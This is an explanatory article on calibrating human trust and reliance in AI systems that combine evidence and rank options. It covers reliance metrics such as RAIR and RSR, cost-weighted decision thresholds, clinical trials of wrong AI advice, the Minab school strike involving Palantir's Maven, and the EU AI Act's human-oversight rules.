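# Calibrating Human Trust in AI Systems That Combine Evidence and Rank Options

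## Calibrated trust and the stages of an AI-assisted decision

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an automated system and how reliable that system is, overall and in each case. The idea comes from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and computerised decision aids in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers in human-computer interaction now apply it to AI systems that advise people on medical diagnosis, credit, hiring and criminal sentencing.

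Many of these systems combine several sources of evidence into one score for each option, a step engineers call fusion or aggregation, and then rank the options by score. Combining the sources removes information about whether they agreed, and ranking the options removes information about how close their scores were. Both are relevant to the person who receives the ranked list and must decide how far to follow it.

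### Two beds and five patients

In an invented example, a hospital has two urgent beds free and five patients who may need them. Three models each estimate the probability that a patient will deteriorate. One uses the scan, another uses the laboratory results, and the third, a language model, uses the clinical notes. The system combines the evidence by averaging the three probabilities, then ranks the patients by that average and recommends the top two for the beds.

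| Patient | Scan model | Laboratory model | Notes model | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 2 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 4 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 5 |

The system recommends giving the beds to A and B. B leads C by only 0.03, and only because of the scan model, since the other two models both put C ahead. Whether the physician on duty should accept the recommendation for B depends on information the average leaves out, such as how often the scan model is right about patients like B.

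### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at risk, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the person's behaviour in following, adjusting or rejecting the system's output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued for separating trust from reliance because earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

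Vulnerability is the element of trust that experiments most easily leave out. A volunteer who loses nothing by misjudging a fictional patient has little need to trust the AI. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found that their experiments did not consistently include the elements that define trust, including vulnerability. Some of those studies may therefore have measured something other than trust.

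Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both definitions depend on how the case turned out, so a sensible person will sometimes overrely. If B recovers without urgent care while C collapses, the physician who accepted the list overrelied, even if accepting it was reasonable given what was known at the time. An adviser who is right nine times in ten is still wrong once, and often nothing identifies that case beforehand. The practical question is whether the person could have told when the system was wrong, and whether the system gave them any information that would help.

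Confidence calibration is a property of the model alone. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Users can still trust a calibrated model far too much or too little, and they can trust a poorly calibrated one about the right amount. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are correct only 70% of the time. A physician who takes the 90% at face value will rely on the model too much, while a colleague who has learned to discount the figure may rely on it about as much as it deserves.

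Good confidence calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. If 40% of the patients on a ward deteriorate, a model that gives every patient 0.40 has perfect confidence calibration but does not help the physician decide whom to put first. A model can also rank patients well with poorly calibrated probabilities. Halving all five averages in the table, for example, would change every stated probability but not the order. A physician filling two beds needs the correct order, while one deciding whether a single patient needs surgery needs an accurate probability.

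### From misuse of automation to calibrated trust

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the concern to the 1980s, when computerised decision aids spread and early studies found users accepting advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant. Operators also disregarded sound information from control systems. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how users might calibrate their trust in decision aids, and in 1994 Lee and Moray described calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do.

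In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two mistakes misuse and disuse, terms that automation researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, commonly caused by frequent false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so some of what looks like poor judgment by users results from decisions made by the people who built or bought the system.

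Lee and See described appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is how well the level of trust matches the system's capability. Too much trust is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and too little is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A physician's trust has poor resolution if it is barely higher for a model that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right 60% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular component or time. With high functional specificity, a physician trusts the scan model and the notes model each according to its own record. With high temporal specificity, that trust also changes with conditions, such as on a night when laboratory results arrive late. Fusion makes functional specificity in particular harder to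 achieve, because a physician who sees only the 0.58 has one thing to trust instead of three.

Calibrating trust is a different aim from raising it, and researchers have not always distinguished the two. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies, selected from more than 1,000 papers, that all compared people's trust with the system's actual ability. Only two concerned medicine, partly because many health studies had tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. In such a study, an explanation that made physicians trust a poor model more would count as a success.

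### Where fusion and ranking fall among the stages

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the third stage, for example, a system may lay out all the options, narrow them to a few, suggest one, or go ahead unless somebody objects in time. The model is useful here because trusting the system means something different at each stage.

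In the hospital, acquisition means scanning, running blood tests and writing notes. The physician has to judge whether the inputs are present, recent and about the right patient. A later stage can hide a failure at this one. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* uses the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a leading example. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system switched to extrapolating its position from speed and heading. The electronic chart merged the navigation data into a single position and kept showing the ship on its intended course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, past lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. The chart didn't show them the underlying data or any sign that the merged position had become less reliable.

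Fusion belongs to the analysis stage, where Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described merging several variables into one value as a high level of automation. The physician must judge how reliable each source is for this kind of patient, whether the sources conflict, and how much weight to give their agreement. Agreement is easy to overvalue. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices. Seeing a photo-based and a specification-based assessment agree made them follow the advice more, although the system was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not. Three models that return 0.55 for patient C may have reached it independently, or they may share a weakness that biases them all in the same direction.

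Ranking starts as analysis and becomes decision selection when there are too few beds for everyone on the list. If five beds were free, the order of the five patients would not affect who gets one. With only two, the patients ranked third and below wait, so the physician has to judge whether the order around that cutoff is reliable. For B and C, this means asking whether a gap of 0.03 exceeds the likely error in the scores. The physician also has to judge whether the list ranks patients by the right criterion, which improving the accuracy of the three models would not settle. Probability of deterioration is different from benefit from an urgent bed, so a patient in fourth place whom prompt treatment would save might have the better claim.

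At the last stage, somebody moves the patients. A physician who gives the order relies on the system by accepting its recommendation. If the system instead assigns the beds itself and allows ten minutes for objections, the physician relies on it by doing nothing, and a busy physician may do so without having formed any view. Wischnewski and colleagues similarly distinguish between systems that cooperate with users, who can take or leave each piece of advice, and systems that take over a delegated task, which users must accept or reject as a whole. Delegation requires more trust because the user depends more on the system.

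An explanation that helps with one of these judgments may be useless for another. From a chart showing that the scan model contributed most to B's 0.58, the physician can see where the number came from, but not whether it is safely above 0.55. A warning that second and third place are nearly tied shows that the order is weak, but not which source to check. The field has no established name for an explanation fitted to one step of the system, but it can be called a "stage-appropriate explanation." For fusion, it shows which sources counted and where they conflict, and for ranking, how firm the order is.

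### Measuring reliance case by case

The simplest way to measure reliance is to record, for each case, whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it. Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice are the good outcomes. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls this the traditional view. This measurement doesn't account for what the person would have done without the AI. A physician who had already decided to admit B before seeing B on the list has agreed with the system but has not necessarily relied on it.

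To get around this, researchers in 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a judgment both before and after the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates from these paired judgments. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people correctly switch to the AI's advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they correctly keep their own answer.

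RAIR = (first judgment wrong, AI right, final decision right) ÷ (all cases with first judgment wrong and AI right)

RSR = (first judgment right, AI wrong, final decision right) ÷ (all cases with first judgment right and AI wrong)

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the denominator of each rate counts every case of its kind, whatever the person finally decided, so both rates run from 0 to 1. Neither rate includes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, the final answer in those cases doesn't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI.

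Suppose two physicians, Dr Moss and Dr Reyes, both predict whether each of 100 patients will deteriorate. Alone, each physician is right 60 times. The AI is right 80 times. Both keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The labels in the last two columns follow Raees and Papangelis, and the counts are fictitious.

| First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Dr Moss | Dr Reyes | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
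|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | 11 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 19 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | 0 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 10 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted |

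For Dr Moss, RAIR is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 and RSR is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70. For Dr Reyes, RAIR is 11 ÷ 30, about 0.37, and RSR is 0. Some more common measures do not show this difference. The agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, is 81% for both physicians. The switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's advice, is 21 out of 40 for both. Each physician follows 81 recommendations from a system that is right 80 times in 100, which looks like nearly perfect calibration overall. But Dr Moss finishes with 75 correct decisions and Dr Reyes with 61, because the AI was right in 18 of the 21 cases where Dr Moss switched and in only 11 of the 21 where Dr Reyes did.

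A high RAIR or RSR means little on its own, because a physician who copied every recommendation would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who ignored the AI would have the reverse. Changes to a system often raise one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations with examples were associated with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR.

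The copying physician would also get 80 decisions right, five more than Dr Moss with the AI. Dr Moss does better with the AI than alone, which researchers call augmentation, but the pair does not achieve synergy, which would require beating the better of the two working alone. Compared with always copying the AI, a person gains one correct decision for each AI error they catch and loses one for each correct recommendation they reject. Dr Moss caught 7 errors and rejected 12 correct recommendations, a net loss of five. To beat the AI with the same 7 catches, Dr Moss could reject at most 6 correct recommendations. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch, so even a person who is quite good at telling right advice from wrong can do worse than the AI alone.

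The two views also give different rates of overreliance for Dr Moss. The traditional view counts every wrong recommendation that Dr Moss followed, which was 13 of 20, or 65%. The view of Schemmer and colleagues considers only the cases where Dr Moss had started out right, and wrong advice changed the decision in 3 in 10 of those. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that used the traditional view, ten that used that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two that used a third scheme, which sorts outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Readers who compare "overreliance" across papers may therefore be comparing different quantities.

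The two rates leave out the ten cases in which the physician and the AI were both wrong, which are the errors least likely to be noticed. They also require a recorded first judgment, which many real workflows never produce, and committing to an answer may change how a person receives advice. Finally, they treat reliance as all or nothing. When the advice is a number, psychologists often measure partial reliance with the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A physician who first put B's risk at 0.40, saw the system's 0.58 and settled on 0.49 moved 0.09 out of a possible 0.18, a weight of 0.5. The weight alone does not show whether the movement was an improvement.

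### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked participants how they felt about the system, but those answers are only loosely related to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation (0.425 squared) in how often they followed it. The difference between attitudes and reliance was clearer in an experiment that Bauhs and Cooke presented in 1994, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe. Information about an expert system made users' confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

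Part of the explanation is that trust is not the only influence on behaviour. Lee and See also list workload, the operator's awareness of the situation and self-confidence among the factors. Someone may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence may matter as much as trust. Lee and Seppelt cite a study of a route-planning aid in which the difference between operators' trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves strongly predicted whether they used it. Two physicians with identical trust scores could therefore treat the same list quite differently if one has twenty years of experience and the other has two.

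The questions in an end-of-session questionnaire also tend to be about the system as a whole, whereas doctors rely on it one patient at a time. Dr Moss and Dr Reyes might both truthfully rate the AI as fairly trustworthy, and their ratings would not show that one of them catches most of its harmful errors and the other catches none. Lee and Seppelt also note that trust shifts gradually as performance changes, and can stay low after a bad spell even when the automation is working well again. A rating may therefore reflect how the system performed in the past.

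Trust ratings are also hard to use as a measure of calibration because they share no unit with reliability. Nobody can say which point on a seven-point scale is right for a system that is correct 80% of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues found that most studies avoid this problem by comparing groups, and count trust as calibrated if people rate a highly reliable system above a less reliable one. This shows that people can put the systems in the right order, but they might still trust both far too much. Some studies instead correlate ratings with reliability, which shows how closely trust follows changes in reliability but not whether it changes by the right amount.

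Behaviour can supply the missing standard if the experimenter can work out what ideal behaviour would be. In one study that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could calculate how many images a participant should delegate; delegating 18 counted as too much trust and 10 as too little. But a participant who delegates 18 images may simply want less work, and researchers can't tell that from the count alone. Many studies therefore record both what people do and what they report, and researchers need to interpret the two separately when they conflict.

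## Why misplaced trust costs most in high-stakes decisions

Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one rarely do the same amount of damage. A physician who accepts a mistaken assessment that a patient can wait may lose the patient, while one who overrides a sound assessment may waste an urgent bed for a night. To find the harm from a person's reliance on a system, multiply the number of errors of each kind by the cost of one such error, then add the results:

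harm = (wrong outputs accepted × cost of each) + (right outputs rejected × cost of each)

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 AI outputs, 900 of which are right. Reviewer X accepts 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and rejects 90 of the 900 right ones. Reviewer Y is more sceptical and accepts only 30 wrong outputs, but rejects 270 right ones. In the table, each rejected right output counts as a loss of 1, and accepting everything and rejecting everything are included for comparison.

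| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Harm at equal costs | Harm if accepting a wrong output costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer X | 60 | 90 | 150 | 690 |
| Reviewer Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 570 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

When accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, reviewer X does better than reviewer Y, although accepting everything would do better still. When it is ten times as bad, Y does better than X and better than accepting or rejecting everything. The two reviewers tie when it is six times as bad. Accepting everything is the best of the four policies below 2.25 times, and rejecting everything is the best above 21 times. The right level of reliance therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the system's accuracy. If reviewers were judged only by how many errors they made,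 X would rank above Y in every setting.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output then finds the right answer some other way, so no harm results. If Y often replaces the AI's mistake with a different one, Y's advantage shrinks.

### The threshold for acting

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let p be the probability that a patient will deteriorate. Leaving the patient on an ordinary ward has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and giving the patient an urgent bed has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Acting is the better choice when

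p × C(miss) ≥ (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p ≥ C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. All five patients in the hospital example are above that threshold, even E at 0.20, so a physician with five free beds would give each patient one.

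Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied this threshold to computer security, where analysts decide whether to investigate or close each alert. They used a standard network traffic dataset and assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With one of their two models, investigating every alert scored at 0.5 or above led to 23,693 missed attacks and 12,959 false alarms. Recalibrating the model's probabilities and lowering the threshold to 0.09 reduced missed attacks to 2,286 but increased false alarms to 20,396. The weighted total of errors fell from 249,889 to 43,256.

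No analysts took part in that simulation, so the saving is what the rule would achieve if people followed it. The lower threshold also added more than 7,000 false alarms, which could push analysts towards disuse.

Confidence calibration also matters more when the threshold is low. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to a group of patients of whom 15% deteriorate. At a threshold of 0.5, the mistake changes nothing, because both figures are far below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.09, all of these patients should get a bed because their actual risk is above the threshold, but none do because the model's estimate is below it.

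A similar threshold applies to accepting the AI's output. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a reviewer should accept only when the output has at least a 10 in 11 chance (about 91%) of being right. The AI in the example is right 90% of the time, so a reviewer who could not tell its right outputs from its wrong ones should reject them all. The harm would then be 900, compared with 1,000 from accepting them all. Y can partly tell them apart, which reduces the harm to 570.

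### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the most direct evidence of what happens when AI advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, ran a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. The clinicians came from hospitals in 13 US states and each saw nine cases of acutely ill patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

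Explanations did not restore the clinicians' accuracy, even though they revealed the fault in the biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Accuracy fell further in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated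 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

How much harm those drops would cause in a clinic also depends on how often the system errs. In the experiment, 30% of the 40 later suggestions were wrong, so a drop of about 60 points on those cases lowers an inexperienced reader's overall accuracy by about 18 points. If only 3% were wrong, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by 1.8 points, and the benefit of good advice on the other 97% might outweigh it. The experiment can't show whether the drop would stay the same size, and readers who met an error only once in 33 cases might be even less prepared for it.

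An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers take a missing prompt as a sign that there is no cancer.

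Sánchez describes a more recent randomised trial of language-model advice, in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the six cases. Physicians in that group reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Training therefore did not prevent the errors from misleading physicians, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect.

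Experience may offer more protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases and found that the higher level was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The study included only 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

Misplaced trust in human advice also causes errors. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. AI differs in scale, because a flaw in one widely sold product affects every hospital that uses it.

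Wrong advice from AI can cause harm, but someone who ignored AI altogether because of the mammography experiments would lose the benefits it brings when it works. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not rise. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI detection raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

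Another trial shows how physicians might lose accuracy by relying too little on AI. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts, but did not test either explanation.

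Sánchez suggests why the screening trials went better than the diagnostic one. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so a physician who couldn't solve the case alone may be unable to tell whether the AI has solved it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier calculation, because when checking takes little effort, it is worth questioning many correct outputs to catch a few wrong ones.

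### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a *Newsweek* analysis, puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

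American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines evidence and recommends options. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also generated courses of action for the units that carried out strikes.

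The error in the underlying intelligence is well documented. US databases listed the site as a military facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Any system that drew only on the main database would have found no conflict to report.

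The role of AI is in dispute. Drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, Torpey reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review identified bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven as failures. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. According to these officials, some of the people using Maven assumed it would warn them if records were out of date or sources contradicted each other, although it is unclear why. If the officials are right, those users trusted the system to make a check it did not make.

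Palantir told Bloomberg there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." After the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

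Others have blamed people and institutions. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the human analysts behind the target lists. They said the site was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that an AI search of public information might have caught the mistake. An article in Lawfare argues that the Pentagon had abandoned practices meant to prevent this kind of error. Torpey reports that the US Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the department's harm-reduction teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

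These accounts differ more about blame than about the sequence of events. A false record came first, and nobody later in the process corrected it. It is unclear whether reviewers would have found the school if they had relied on Maven less. The claim that they relied on it too much comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. Testing it would require records of what the reviewers saw, what they believed the system had checked, and how long they spent on the site.

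They probably had little time. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over 40 an hour, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmation. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without that check, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

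### Why reliance is hard to calibrate when stakes are high

People usually learn how far to trust a tool by using it and seeing what happens. In high-stakes work, the outcome may come too late for them to learn much from it. A cancer that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked may surface between screening rounds, by which time the radiologist has read thousands of other images. A recruiter who rejects a candidate on a system's advice never finds out how that candidate would have done in the job, so a system biased against good candidates can look reliable for years.

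Even when outcomes are available, one person may see too few of them to judge the system. Sánchez describes an external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had been using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected only a third of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals had used it routinely without recognising how poorly it performed. A clinician handling one alert at a time can notice a false alarm but cannot easily see how the model performs across a hospital.

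The same review describes an audit of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The audit compared 49,618 patients and found that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. In the researchers' simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted spending accurately, so a user who checked its predictions against later spending would have found nothing wrong.

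Rare errors are also hard to detect from a track record. A system that is wrong in 2% of cases has a 36% chance of getting all 50 of its first cases right. Such a record is good reason to be impressed, but it is also consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%.

Higher stakes lower the error rate that a person can accept, so it takes more evidence to show that a system is reliable enough. When accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the tolerable error rate is 1 in 11, and a person needs to see 32 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident that the system's error rate is no higher than that. When it does a hundred times as much harm, the tolerable rate is 1 in 101, and the same confidence takes about 300 correct outputs in a row. A physician may see only a few dozen cases of a particular kind in a year, and the system may have changed before the physician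 has seen 300.

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, describe military coalitions as an extreme case. Partners may assemble quickly and use each other's AI tools, so analysts work with systems they have never trained with. An enemy may manipulate the data, which also drift from what the models learned from. An analyst may therefore have no chance to learn which kinds of input the system gets wrong. Tomsett and colleagues propose that the system should supply that information by explaining its outputs and reporting how uncertain it is. They support this proposal with an argument and an invented scenario, and did not test whether analysts would use the information well.

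When time is short, people are also less able to check the output themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI. The article also reports that users defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Long use of an AI system may weaken the skills people need to check it. In four Polish endoscopy centres that Sánchez discusses, doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI detection came into routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the doctors' skill did decline, they are less able to catch what the AI misses, even if its accuracy stays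 the same.

Little research has tested trust in AI under high-stakes conditions. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six empirical studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, participants' trust ratings fell modestly after the errors, and their reliance fell by less. In another of the six, a higher-risk scenario affected what people said about their trust more than what they did. Six studies are limited evidence, and in several of them participants only read about the risk and did not face it themselves. But if the pattern holds, people who say they have become more cautious may still follow the system almost as often as before.

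### Decisions without a checkable answer

This way of calculating harm assumes that someone can eventually tell whether the AI was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied this assumption to decisions where it fails. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance because the hiker followed correct advice. They don't assess whether distance was the right thing to consider, or whether the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear or turned back.

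Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small-world and large-world problems. In a small world, the decision maker can list the options, the possible states of affairs and the consequences, even if some of the probabilities still need working out. In a large world, some of these can't be known. Trust calibration needs a fixed problem with settled goals and alternatives, a correct answer against which to judge the AI, and a standard of correctness that doesn't change. But people often form their preferences while they are deciding, and an AI adviser may influence those preferences and so change the standard by which they judge its advice.

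On this view, following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way of coping with uncertainty. A person might instead follow a rule, or take small steps that are easy to reverse. Benk and Sokol argue that in many experiments, researchers turn a large-world problem into an artificial small-world one so that they can score the answers, and then study only whether people delegated correctly.

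Many high-stakes decisions do contain a question with a checkable answer, even if the answer arrives late or nobody looks it up in time. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer, and hospital staff can see whether a patient on a ward deteriorates overnight. The building in Minab was a school, with a public website and a public entry on Google Maps. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but they object to treating it as a general account of good decision making.

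Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that the field needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues, for example, define good reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision maker who knows the value of every outcome and updates probabilities perfectly. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach works only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

The critique applies even to the two-reviewer example. Researchers can check whether each output was right, but they can't check the ten-to-one ratio, because no later test will show how many needless recalls for further screening are as bad as one missed cancer. Patients, radiologists and hospital managers may reasonably disagree about that ratio, which determines whether X or Y is the better reviewer. Researchers can measure how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones without settling on a ratio, but they can't say how much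 people should rely on the system without one.

Both kinds of question arose in Iran as well. There was a definite answer to whether a site was a school, but not, at least at the time, to whether hitting more targets faster would win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address this larger question and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Perfectly calibrated trust in each of Maven's recommendations might have spared the school, but it would not have corrected that mistake.

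### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI in uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on.

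Under Article 14, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which fits the conclusion that the right level of reliance depends on the stakes. But the article calls for awareness of overreliance, and awareness is easier to provide than reliance that matches the system's accuracy. The 44 physicians in the language-model trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, but wrong advice still misled them. The article also does not address underreliance, so a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 outputs would show no sign of overreliance, the only bias the article names.

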